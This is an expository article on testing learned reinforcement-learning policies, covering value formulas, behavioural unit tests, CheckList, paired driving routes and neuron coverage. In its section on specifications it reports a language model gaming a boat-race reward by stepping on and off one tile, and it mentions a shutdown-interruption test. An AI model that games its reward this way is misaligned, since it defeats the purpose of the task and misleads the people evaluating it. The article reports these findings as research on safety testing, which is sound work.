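# Testing learned policies when it is unclear which situations matter

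## What a learned policy is and why passing a test proves little

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Today the rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose coefficients, called weights, are set during training. These policies play video games, steer vehicles, move robot arms and operate other software.

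Testers need to find a policy's failures before anyone relies on it, but the policy can meet far more situations than they can try, and its weights don't show which ones are worth testing. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difficulty to the program's logic now coming from training instead of from code written by programmers. A policy can also look robust only because its developers tested it on the same scenario they trained it on, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as one of the ways the technique fails silently.

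### The basic terms, on a small grid with lava

Researchers often study such questions on toy grids. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used five-by-five grids with one lava cell and one goal. Each run ended when the agent reached the goal, stepped into the lava or used up fifty moves. The grid below follows that pattern with different rewards.

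```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  B  L  .  .
A  .  D  .  G
C  .  .  .  .
```

L is the lava and G is the goal. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Every move subtracts 0.0005 from the agent's total reward, reaching the goal adds 1, and entering the lava subtracts 9. The agent starts at A in 90% of runs, at C in 9.9% and at B in 0.1%.

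A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here the agent's cell. (Strictly, it also includes the number of moves left, but that makes no difference on the short routes below.) The *state space* is the set of all states. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point. This setup is a *Markov decision process*, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines by six parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The table of next-state probabilities is the *environment model*. In the grid this model is trivial because every move has one certain result, and the episodes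 are too short to need discounting.

The *value* V(s) of a policy is the total reward it collects on average from state s onwards. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. V∗ and Q∗ are these functions for the best possible policy. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a single policy attains V∗ from every state, so the best policy does not depend on the starting point. In the grid, we can calculate these values by counting moves. The goal is four moves from A along a straight row, so V∗(A) = 1 − 4 × 0.0005 = 0.998. If the agent first steps down to C, the shortest route takes six moves in all, so Q∗(A, down) = 0.997. The best route from B also takes four moves, so V∗(B) = 0.998, but Q∗(B, right) = −9.0005 because the cell to the right is lava.

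Suppose training has produced the following policy. From A, the agent goes down to C, along the bottom row and up to the goal. From B it walks right, into the lava.

A *test case* is a starting situation together with a rule, called the *oracle*, for judging what the policy then does. "Start at A; the agent must reach the goal and never touch lava" is a test case, and the policy passes it. An episode that violates the requirement is a *failure*, even if the policy is not to blame. For example, an agent walled in by lava would fail under any policy. In software engineering, a *unit test* checks one small part of a program by itself, with a given input and an expected output. A *regression test* is an old test that developers rerun after a change to see whether something that used to work has broken.

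The policy succeeds when it starts in A or C, as it does in 99.9% of episodes. If testers draw a hundred episodes from the same distribution of starting cells, the chance that all of them succeed is about 90%.

### Three things that "matters" can mean

A tester who asks which states matter may want to know how often the agent is in each one. The *operating distribution* is how often each situation occurs when the policy is in real use. In the grid, the agent passes through C in almost every episode.

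Another question is how much the outcome depends on the action taken in a state, which is called *state importance*. In some states any reasonable action leads to much the same result, while in others one wrong action ruins the episode. One simple measure of state importance is the difference between the highest and lowest Q∗ among the actions in that state, which is 0.001 at A and about 10 at B.

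The tester may also want to know where the policy is likely to be wrong, which depends on the particular network. A policy that already handles a common and dangerous state well doesn't need to be fixed there.

These properties come apart easily, and testing methods that pursue one of them can miss the others. An identity from the theory of reinforcement learning shows how they combine. Write J for the average total reward per episode, N(s) for the number of visits to state s that the tested policy makes in an average episode, and π(s) for the action it takes there. Then

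J(best) − J(policy) = Σ over s of N(s) × [V∗(s) − Q∗(s, π(s))].

The bracketed term is the loss in state s, which is how much value the policy's action gives up there, assuming perfect play afterwards. It is never negative, and it is zero wherever the policy picks a best action. If the policy randomises, the term uses the average of Q∗ over the policy's actions.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved the general form, known as the performance difference lemma, for any two policies. Agarwal and colleagues credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford and add that several earlier analyses contained it implicitly. Kakade and Langford used discounted rewards and rescaled visit frequencies. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) gives the version with discounted visit counts that are not rescaled, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023)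 notes that versions for fixed-length episodes are very common in the literature.

To prove the formula, we first add up the losses over one episode of the tested policy. At each step, the loss is V∗ of the current state minus Q∗ of the action taken, and Q∗ of that action equals the reward received plus, on average, V∗ of the next state. In the sum, each intermediate V∗ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This leaves V∗ of the starting state minus the rewards the policy collected, which is the shortfall for that episode. Averaging over episodes and grouping the steps by state gives the formula.

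Suppose the agent visits one state 0.9 times per episode, with a loss of 0.001, and another 0.001 times per episode, with a loss of 10. The first contributes 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 to the shortfall, and the second contributes 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, about eleven times as much. These states are cells A and B in the grid, with the loss at B rounded from 9.9985. The table adds cells C and D. D is below the lava, and the policy would step up into the lava if the agent ever stood there.

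| Cell | Visits per episode | Best minus worst action | What the policy does | Loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | takes a detour | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.001 | 10 | enters the lava | 10 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.999 | 0.0005 | takes a shortest route | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 10 | would enter the lava | 10 | 0 |

The total is 0.0109. A direct calculation confirms this, with the best policy averaging 0.99795 per episode and the tested one 0.98705. More than nine tenths of the difference comes from a cell where one episode in a thousand begins. The most visited of the four cells contributes nothing. D also contributes nothing, although the policy is wrong there and the stakes are as high as in any other cell.

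The bracket in the formula combines the stakes in a state with the policy's error there. A tester who does not yet know what the policy does in a state can still bound the loss, since it cannot exceed the difference in value between the best and worst actions. At A, one decision can lose at most 0.001, whatever the network has learned, so a test there cannot reveal a large loss. A test at B might find no loss or a loss of 10.

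### Why the formula is hard to use

The visits N(s) depend on the policy being tested, so they can change when the policy does. Suppose developers retrain the network, and afterwards the agent at A goes up where it used to go down, and then right through B. Going up from A is exactly as bad as going down, since each adds two moves, a loss of 0.001. The action at B is also unchanged, so neither decision has become worse. But the agent now visits B 0.901 times per episode, B contributes about 9, and nine episodes in ten end in the lava. A tester who dismissed B as too rare to matter would have been right only about the old version.

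The situations a policy encounters also change without any retraining, because people react to the system. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) studied agents that cook with a human partner in a video game. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, they point out that deploying an agent changes the inputs it receives, so developers never have the true distribution of performance in advance. Trials with people help only in part, because rare cases seldom appear in a sample of affordable size but do appear once many people use the system.

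V∗ is a greater obstacle. It is easy to work out for a grid of 25 cells, but nobody knows the value of perfect driving for a car in traffic, and if it were easy to compute there would be little reason to train a network. One can rearrange the lemma to remove V∗: the shortfall also equals a sum over the states that the *best* policy visits, weighted by how much better the best policy's action is there, measured by the tested policy's own values. Testers can estimate those values by running the policy, but they now need to know which states the best policy visits, which is also unknown. Kakade and Langford describe this as a mismatch of measures. Even if no action seems much better than the policy's own in the states it frequents, large improvements may be possible in states that only a good policy reaches.

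Their example is a chain of states in which two of three actions lead back and one leads towards the goal. A policy that picks actions at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to get from the far end to the goal, which is about 10¹⁵ steps when n = 50. Every run of practical length ends without a reward. All actions look equally good in those runs, and a tester can't tell from them how poor the policy is.

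So the formula is more useful as a guide than as something to calculate. A tester can use it to see what a complete answer would have to contain, and what a method leaves out if it accounts for only one of frequency, stakes and error.

### What a unit test relies on in ordinary code

A programmer could write the controller for the lava grid by hand: if the cell to the right is lava, move down; otherwise move right until the goal's column, then move up or down to the goal. A unit test places the agent at B and checks that it moves down. Every state with lava to the right runs through the same line of code, so this one state can represent the whole class. The programmer can also call this rule on its own, and knows from the specification (never enter lava) which answer is correct.

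A neural network weakens each of these supports, especially the first. Every input passes through the same kind of arithmetic with the same weights, and there is no line of code for "lava to the right" that a tester could read. A tester can still group situations together, but nothing guarantees that the network treats them alike.

Knott and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they wrote unit tests for their cooking agents. They say that one or two tests per kind of situation would normally be enough for software. But a learned agent's behaviour can vary a good deal with details that ought to be irrelevant, so they wrote several versions of each test, with small changes in the positions of the agent, its partner and the objects on the counters.

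Details this small can make a policy fail completely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a grid in which the agent crosses a lava lake by a bridge. The researchers trained agents on one layout for a million steps, then moved the bridge up or down by a single cell. Agents trained with Rainbow and A2C, two standard learning algorithms of the time, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 per episode on the changed layouts. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) puts the best attainable score on this grid at roughly 40. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. A tester would very likely have counted both layouts as the same situation, "cross by the bridge", and taken success on one as evidence for the other.

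This evidence is seriously limited because the agents had seen only one layout. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that training on many variants would have made the moved bridge a far easier test. But narrow training has been common practice in the field, and it causes problems for larger networks too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered classic Atari games, mostly to make them easier, and tested agents from several families of algorithms on 17 games. In one game they stopped all the cars on a road that the player has to cross. In *Space Invaders* they moved the protective shields sideways by one to three pixels, a change people often do not notice. Across all the variations, the scores of every type of agent fell markedly, while human players in a study of 128 people coped far better. The size of the drop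 varied between agents. One family that reasons over objects lost about 20%, and another agent, IMPALA, still scored above the human reference on average.

In *Pong*, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position is nearly as informative as the ball's, and agents learn to rely on it. When Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent while the ball was on its way to the agent, performance dropped. The shortcut works in every rally of the standard game, so even a million successful rallies would not show how the agent plays against a frozen opponent. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the network did not help much either, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. The network did have classes of inputs that it treated alike, but these depended on the position of the opponent's paddle, which no tester had thought to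 vary independently of the ball.

Çağatan and Zhao gave text versions of the same lava grids to four language models from 2025, without training them on the task. On the grid with the moved bridge, GPT-5-mini averaged −34.12. The best of the four, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged −6.54, with large differences between runs. In one GPT-5-mini episode, the agent went round the lava and reached the goal. In another, it moved up while still beneath a lava cell, after reasoning wrongly that it was in line with the gap. The prompts did not explain the goal or the rewards, so part of the low score reflects having to guess the rules, and newer models may well do better. But a tester who had watched only the successful episode would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5-mini could reliably solve this kind of grid.

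A passed test still gives some information about similar situations, because networks generalise, often well. But the test is only a sample from the class of similar situations, whereas in ordinary code it could represent the whole class. If a policy fails in 5% of the variants of a situation, it passes a test on one randomly drawn variant with probability 0.95, and passes on all of ten such variants with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

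### Parts and specifications

Testing parts alone also becomes harder, because the weights that produce the action at B also produce the action everywhere else. A tester can check the action at a single state, but cannot certify that part of the network separately and then leave it alone. If the network has a memory, its action also depends on earlier observations, so reaching B from the left gives it a different input from starting an episode there. Regression tests are less useful too, because retraining can change all the weights at once, whereas editing one function in ordinary code leaves the others as they were. A test suite made for one version of a policy may also not suit the next. According to *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most methods build their test suites around the policy under test, and the suites' relevance to other policies is unclear.

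Whether a single decision is good also depends on what follows it. Mazouni and colleagues observe that most work on verifying neural networks looks at single calls, as in image classification, and ignores sequences of decisions. Another grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows why sequences matter. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but afterwards, on average, nine in ten of its moves are random. Drinking would be a good decision if the agent could still walk straight to the coin, but the random moves make it take much longer. An oracle that judges only the decision to drink, and assumes competent play afterwards, would pass it.

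The reward function specifies how to score what happens, but testers can use it as an oracle only if it matches what people want. In a boat race from the same collection, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so moving back and forth over one tile earns as much as sailing round the track. Çağatan and Zhao found GPT-5-mini stepping on and off a single tile in this way. An agent that did this would pass a test that required a certain number of points, even if it never finished a lap.

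A policy can pass a test for the wrong reason even when the oracle records the right thing. In a grid that checks whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and deliberately walked into it. The score was correct, because the agent did not resist interruption. But the result could change in a slightly different grid where the tile looks less like an item to collect, and someone who had seen only the score would not expect that.

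### The reply that tests never prove anything

Tests do not prove ordinary software correct either, and researchers who test policies openly acknowledge this limit. Knott and colleagues grant that unit tests guarantee nothing, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. An ordinary program can also behave differently on one input than on similar ones, for example when a number grows too large for its storage.

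A passed unit test supports a conclusion about untested inputs because the tester can read the code and see which inputs share a path. Without the code, the same test would support much less. Someone testing a learned policy lacks that kind of knowledge, even with full access to the weights. However, a tester can easily run a policy through many thousands of episodes in a simulator, and a large number of varied passes is better evidence than a single pass. Learned policies are therefore still worth testing, but a pass doesn't justify the same conclusions as it would for ordinary code.

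### Which methods look for which states

Methods for choosing tests emphasize different parts of the formula. One method runs the policy on situations drawn from its operating distribution and estimates a failure rate, which weights each state by how often the agent visits it. In the lava grid, this method needs about a thousand episodes on average to encounter cell B once. Ranking states by importance is based on the stakes and would put B and D at the top, even though the agent never reaches D.

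Automated search looks for states where the policy is wrong. Mazouni and colleagues describe genetic algorithms that start with a population of test cases, recombine and mutate them, run the policy on each, and keep those that reveal wrong behaviour. If the search can place the agent in any state, it will find D as easily as B, and someone then has to work out whether the agent could ever reach the state it found. People who write tests by hand rely on their guesses about both what is at stake in each state and where the policy is likely to be wrong.

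Coverage criteria, which list what a test suite has to exercise, are not aimed directly at any of the three. They spread the tests out, which makes sense when the tester doesn't know where the failures are. Formal verification tries to prove a property for a whole region of states at once. It usually requires access to the weights, a formal model of the environment, or both. ProVe, a verification tool in the survey by Mazouni and colleagues, needs no environment model and reports the percentage of the input area in which the network violates a property. This measure gives a region that the agent never enters the same weight as an equally large one that it crosses in every episode.

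## Writing behavioural tests by hand

The simplest way to choose test situations is to have people list the ones they would worry about and write down what the policy should do in each. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) did this in *ToyBox* for *Breakout*, the Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. They rebuilt the game so that it could start from any position, then tested some common beliefs about agents that play it well.

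One belief was that these agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall, because a ball trapped above the bricks scores very quickly. Foley and colleagues gave two trained agents walls in which a single brick still blocked a tunnel, and ran 30 trials for each brick. Both agents sent the ball to their usual places regardless of the wall, one to the right of the screen and the other to the centre column, so the researchers rejected the claim. They also launched the ball at many different angles. The agents coped well except when the ball flew horizontally, but no player could have scored then, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls for ever. Hand-written tests can be impossible to pass, and later suites check for this.

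### Unit tests for a cooking partner

Knott and colleagues made the idea into a general procedure. Their agents play a version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The procedure has three steps:

1. List situations in words, such as a finished soup left on the counter, or a partner who has stopped playing.
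2. Turn each one into a concrete test, with exact positions, a program that plays the partner, a time limit and a success condition that would be obvious to a person.
3. Train some agents, watch their games, play with them in ways people normally wouldn't, and add the new situations this suggests.

The tests fall into three categories. In a *state robustness* test, the right behaviour hardly depends on the partner. For example, if the partner already holds a dish and the agent is best placed to fetch an onion, the agent should fetch one. In an *agent robustness* test, the right behaviour depends on what kind of partner the agent has. If a stubborn partner insists on delivering the soup in its hands, the agent should get out of the way. Tests of *agent robustness with memory* also require the agent to use what happened earlier. For example, a partner who has left the keyboard looks, at any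 one moment, like one who is pausing to think, so the agent needs the previous steps to tell that it should deliver the soup itself. The full suite has five kinds of situation in the first category, three in the second and two in the third.

Each kind of situation comes in several variants, and the score is the average share of successes over 50 runs. Variants and repeated runs reduce different sources of error. Suppose a tester draws k variants at random and runs each one n times. Then

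variance of the score = B/k + W/(k × n),

where B is the variance of the true success rate between variants, and W is the average variance of a single run's result within a variant. More runs of the same variant shrink only the second term. If a policy always succeeds in half of the variants and always fails in the rest, one variant gives a score of 0% or 100% even after a million runs. Ten variants give a score near 50%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Variants written by hand are not a random draw, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it explains why one carefully repeated test can still mislead.

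To check whether their tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues also ran them on a planning agent, which lists the jobs to be done, picks one and works out a path. At its most capable settings, it scored 86% on state tests, 95% on agent tests and 75% on memory tests. This makes it unlikely that many of the tests are impossible. However, the planning agent has almost no memory, so its 75% suggests that a competent agent can pass many of the memory tests without remembering anything about its partner.

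### Test scores and average reward

The tested agents learned by reinforcement learning with simulated partners. Some partners were networks that imitated recorded human games, and others were planners with human-like habits. For comparison, Knott and colleagues measured each agent's *validation reward*, its average reward with 20 partners held out from training, half imitators and half planners. To avoid overfitting their procedure to the kitchen layouts they had developed it on, they used four layouts designed afterwards.

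None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. Starting training episodes from states recorded in games between two people raised test scores in all but one combination of test category and partner type. Validation reward stayed level for agents trained with imitators and fell for those trained with planners. In one layout, however, agents trained with planners became worse at the agent robustness tests.

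Test scores and validation reward sometimes agreed. Training with a group of imitators improved both, while training with a group of planners usually left both unchanged or made them worse. Knott and colleagues call the planner result surprising, but suspect that the planners differed too much from one another for the agents to learn well. A mixed group of imitators and planners gave about the same test scores as imitators alone and a clearly higher validation reward. That gain came entirely from one layout, and it may partly reflect familiarity, because the validation partners were also a mix of imitators and planners.

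Knott and colleagues also tested the simulated partners themselves, and the contrast there is sharper. The best imitators passed 21% of the state tests, while planners fitted to human games passed 81%, yet their average validation rewards were similar, at 71.8 and 77.7.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) state this problem generally in *Position*. If two policies have the same score on a metric but differ in a property one cares about, the metric does not identify the property. A behavioural test should therefore add a measurement of the policies' actions that differs whenever the property does. Average reward clearly does not meet this standard for robustness. A finite list of tests does not meet it either, since two agents can act alike in ten kinds of situation and differ in an eleventh, but it can distinguish some agents that average reward cannot. Researchers still report average reward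 for this game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports it separately for each layout, which helps to locate weak spots but still averages over the rare situations within each layout.

It is less clear whether a higher test score means an agent is a better partner for people. The state tests put agents in unusual positions, and training from varied positions makes these more familiar, so we would expect those scores to rise. Knott and colleagues first tried testing with real people, but human play varied so much that they would have needed a huge sample. They therefore had no independent measure of success with people to check the tests against. The scores also aren't failure rates, because the suite does not weight situations by how often they occur or how much is at stake.

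### Three kinds of test from language processing

A year earlier, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had proposed CheckList, a more systematic way to think up tests for language processing. The tester draws a table with a row for each capability, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test, then tries to fill every cell.

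A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers, much like a unit test. An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant in the input and checks that the output stays the same. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. The table gives examples for a Google service that classified text as positive, negative or neutral.

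| Type of test | Example | Expected result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 54.2% |
| Invariance | replace a place name in a tweet | no change | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | add "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline | not more positive | 34.6% |

These rates describe a service from 2019 and are weak evidence about current language models. But they show how a specific weakness can go unnoticed in an average. BERT, a research model of the time, was right on 91.5% of the sentences with negation in a standard validation set, but it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

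Invariance and directional tests are attractive for learned policies because the tester doesn't need to know the best action, only how two results should relate. But a test that compares actions can report a failure when nothing is wrong. In the lava grid, an agent at C can start a shortest route by moving either up or right, so it loses nothing if an irrelevant change makes it switch from one to the other. Comparing how the episodes turn out with and without the change avoids this false alarm.

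Ribeiro and colleagues also studied how well people find bugs with the method. The Microsoft team behind a heavily tested commercial service used it for about five hours, thought of roughly 30 tests and found many bugs they had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 serious bugs each. Six others received a list of capabilities and found 5.5, and the last six also had templates for generating many sentences at once and found 6.2. Most of the gain came with the list, although the groups were small. The participants rated the seriousness of the bugs themselves, but a new rater reached nearly the same totals.

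### Checking what a planner expects to happen

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai et al., 2022) adapts CheckList to reinforcement learning agents that plan. The tested agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that send troops along two lanes towards the opponent's bases. Before each move, the agent builds a tree of possible futures, using learned models to predict what each purchase would lead to and the agent's chance of winning from there. The tests check these predictions, so they can find an error even when the chosen move turns out well.

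A tester writes rules that a correct prediction should follow. *Static* rules apply to one predicted state. For example, a player can't have a certain type of troop without the building that produces it. *Transition* rules apply to a step from one state to the next. For example, a base never regains health. *Symmetry* rules are invariance tests. For example, if the two lanes swap places, the predictions for them should swap too.

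The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a set of simpler opponents. Lam and colleagues examined one game that it lost, which contained 103,520 predicted steps. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the agent predicted that the enemy's top base would gain more than five points of health, which the rules of the game make impossible. In 663 predicted states, it had troops that none of its buildings could produce. A developer could investigate these errors, but they don't measure how badly the agent plays, because nobody counted how many of them changed a move.

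Seven graduate students who had never seen the game then wrote 126 rules in two hours, which included a half-hour tutorial. The researchers judged that 98 of these followed from the game's logic, 12 described things that usually hold, and 16 were wrong. About one rule in eight would have reported a tester's mistake as a fault in the agent. Of the usable rules, 68% were original rather than variations on examples the students had seen. The students worked very differently. One wrote 41 usable rules, mostly about the permitted ranges of a few quantities, while another wrote only 13 but covered ten different kinds of error.

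This version of CheckList requires predictions that people can read. It therefore does not work for planners such as MuZero, which search over learned internal codes, or for policies that output only an action.

### What the testers leave out

A hand-written suite contains only the tests someone thought of. In the CheckList experiment, unaided participants tested about three capabilities on average, while those given a list of capabilities tested more than seven. Lists and colleagues help people think of more tests, but the people who write the lists also miss some. The Microsoft team thought of tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, such as tests for sentiment hidden in a hashtag like "#IHateYou".

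Knott and colleagues respond to this with the third step of their procedure, and they expect a suite to keep growing as people discover new failures. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) shows how productive probing can be. The researchers built a driving planner that receives a list of nearby objects, so they could easily move or delete one and see what the planner did. It swerved around roadworks even when they had moved them to the opposite lane. When they left the roadworks in the planner's own lane but removed the cones, it drove on as if nothing were there, because it had learned to react to cones. A tester who started from a list of road situations might never have thought of removing the cones. Automated search can also find failures nobody expected, but Knott and colleagues point out that an unrestricted adversary is useless here, because a partner who stands at the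 serving counter makes every agent fail.

Requiring an obvious right answer excludes situations where several actions are reasonable. If the partner in the onion example held nothing, the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on how the partner likes to play. Knott and colleagues dropped such cases. They say these were fairly rare and the remaining tests were hard enough for the agents of the time, and they suggest accepting any of several reasonable behaviours in future. The omission still matters for a suite about collaboration, because adjusting to a partner's preferences is a large part of working together, and the right action is least obvious in advance when it depends on those preferences.

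Knott and colleagues concede that even a perfect score would not prove robustness. They argue that the suite could still reveal weaknesses because existing agents scored low, and that people should put more work into better measures once high scores become routine. This justifies taking a low score seriously but gives little support to a high one. Ribeiro and colleagues had the same difficulty with fairness. The commercial services passed simple checks, such as correctly labelling "I am a black woman" as neutral, and the researchers concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail tests that easy.

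### Driving tests in matched pairs

When a car crashes in a test that adds something new to the road, the new element may have caused the crash, or the road may have been difficult anyway. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) separates these explanations with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but only one contains the change under test. Some of the 17 kinds of change, such as roadworks in a neighbouring lane, should make no difference to how the car drives, so they act as invariance tests for a whole drive. Others require the car to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, brake for an animal, or wait at a completely blocked road.

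The success rate of seven learned driving models fell by 22.8% on average, relative to the unchanged routes. For the four strongest models, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that a score combining successful drives with traffic violations fell by 53.6% when the situation called for unfamiliar behaviour and by 7.2% when the car had to slow down for something that looked unusual. The models did best at ignoring irrelevant objects.

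The roadworks tests are a good reason to use several variants. Removing the cones cut the *PlanT 2.0* planner's score from 100 to 0, as the earlier probing would suggest. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, depended instead on the main warning sign, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. A suite built only around the first model's weakness would have missed the weakness in TransFuser++.

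To check that the routes are possible, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based driver to handle the new situations, and it successfully completed 95.3% of the changed routes. But this driver reads exact positions from the simulator, so its success does not prove that a car with only a camera could do as well. This limitation matters for the hardest test, a wall across the road that usually has a photograph of a road on it, because a camera could mistake the photograph for a real road. The four strongest models all fell from about 100 to 0 on this test. The photograph does not fully explain these failures, because TransFuser++ also failed to react even though it has a laser scanner that measures distance.

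The size of a drop can be misleading without the original score. The driving score of TCP, an older model, fell by only 0.8% on the changed routes, but it started at 24.7 out of 100, so it had little room to fall. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran the tests in a simulator and do not claim that the results carry over to real roads. They forbid developers to train on the new scenarios so that the tests stay informative.

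Developers of newer driving systems already use these routes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports both the overall result and the gap between paired routes for a system with versions built on the large commercial models Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. *BLUE* (2026) combines the routes with Bench2Drive, an older suite that groups 44 scenarios by five skills, such as merging and giving way, much like the rows of a CheckList table.

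People still have to invent each change in these suites, but software can help select the tests. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that runs a group of different policies on candidate tests from any source. It keeps a varied set of tests that are solvable but difficult, so that the suite will also be useful for policies outside the group. This can remove impossible or redundant tests, but it can't add a situation missing from the candidates.

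## Coverage measured inside the network

A hand-written test suite doesn't show what its writers forgot to test. In ordinary software, programmers partly solve this with a tool that records which lines of the program run during the tests. The share of lines that run is called *code coverage*. A test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs, so each line that no test runs is a place to add a test.

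Code coverage is nearly useless for testing a neural network, because almost every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured it on fifteen networks that read handwritten digits, recognised objects, steered cars or detected malicious files. For each network, ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code. The paper therefore proposed measuring coverage by neurons instead of lines of code.

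### Neuron coverage on a small network

A *neuron* is one of the small computing units that make up a network. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, called ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated when its output is higher than a chosen threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of tests is then

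neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (number of neurons).

Suppose a small network steers the agent in the lava grid. It receives r, the number of columns between the agent's column and the goal's, counting the goal's own, and l, which is 1 if the cell to the right is lava and 0 otherwise. It has four ReLU neurons:

- n₁ = max(0, r − 1)
- n₂ = max(0, 2 − r)
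- n₃ = max(0, r − 3l)
- n₄ = max(0, r + 2l − 4)

The agent moves right if n₃ is greater than n₄, and otherwise moves down. From A, it walks along the row to the goal while r falls from 4 to 1. At B, r is 3 and l is 1, so n₃ is 0, n₄ is 1, and the agent steps down, away from the lava. The table gives each neuron's highest output during the tests.

| Tests | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | Coverage, t = 0 | Coverage, t = 2 |
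|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| run from A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| runs from A and B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

The run from B activates a neuron that no other test had activated when the threshold is 0, but it adds no coverage when the threshold is 2, even though the agent's choice at B is one of the most important in the grid.

Suppose training had produced a network with the same four neurons, except that a high n₄ also made the agent move right. This agent walks into the lava at B. The neurons still have the same outputs at B, so both columns of the table stay the same. Coverage depends only on which neurons the tests activate, so the tester still needs an oracle to notice the failure. The measure also gives every neuron equal weight, so n₁ and n₂ make up half of the score even though they have no influence on the action.

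Counting neurons one at a time also misses combinations. Pei and colleagues motivate their measure with an imagined network that distinguishes faces from cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to red things, and the network misclassifies a clown with a red nose as a car. They point out that ordinary test photos would rarely include a red-nosed clown. But neuron coverage doesn't require one either, because an ordinary face activates the first neuron and a red car activates the second.

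The comparison with lines of code weakens as the threshold rises. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero has no influence on later neurons, so it is a little like a line that did not run. A neuron that outputs 0.7 does influence later neurons, but it counts as unused if the threshold is 0.75. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, make this objection and add that neurons in a layer work together, so a single neuron is a poor equivalent of a program statement.

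### Why reported percentages differ so much

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) write in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that a few inputs are usually enough to reach high neuron coverage. But when Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through the small network LeNet-1, they covered only 57.7% of its neurons.

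Most of the difference comes from what counts as activated. In this experiment the threshold was 0.75. Where layers had different ranges, Pei and colleagues rescaled the outputs so that the least active neuron in each layer had the value 0 and the most active had the value 1. A neuron then counted as activated only if its output came close to the highest in its layer for at least one image. By their count, LeNet-1 has 52 neurons, and 30 of them met this condition. With a threshold of 0 and no rescaling, a neuron's output only has to be positive for one of 10,000 images.

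In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured BERT's coverage on the same 5,000 texts at three thresholds. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0.25, 99.9% at 0.5 and 83% at 0.75. At the two lower thresholds, a new test could add almost no coverage, however unusual it was.

Coverage also depends on the network. The same 10,000 digits covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1 and 83.6% of those in LeNet-5, a larger network in the same family, while a full test set of PDF files covered every neuron in the networks that detect malicious PDFs. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a neuron. In a language model, each unit produces one output per word or word fragment, and Ren and colleagues averaged these outputs over the whole text, which can hide a brief peak. A coverage figure such as 80% therefore means little without the threshold, the scaling and the definition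 of a neuron, and studies that differ in these are not measuring the same thing.

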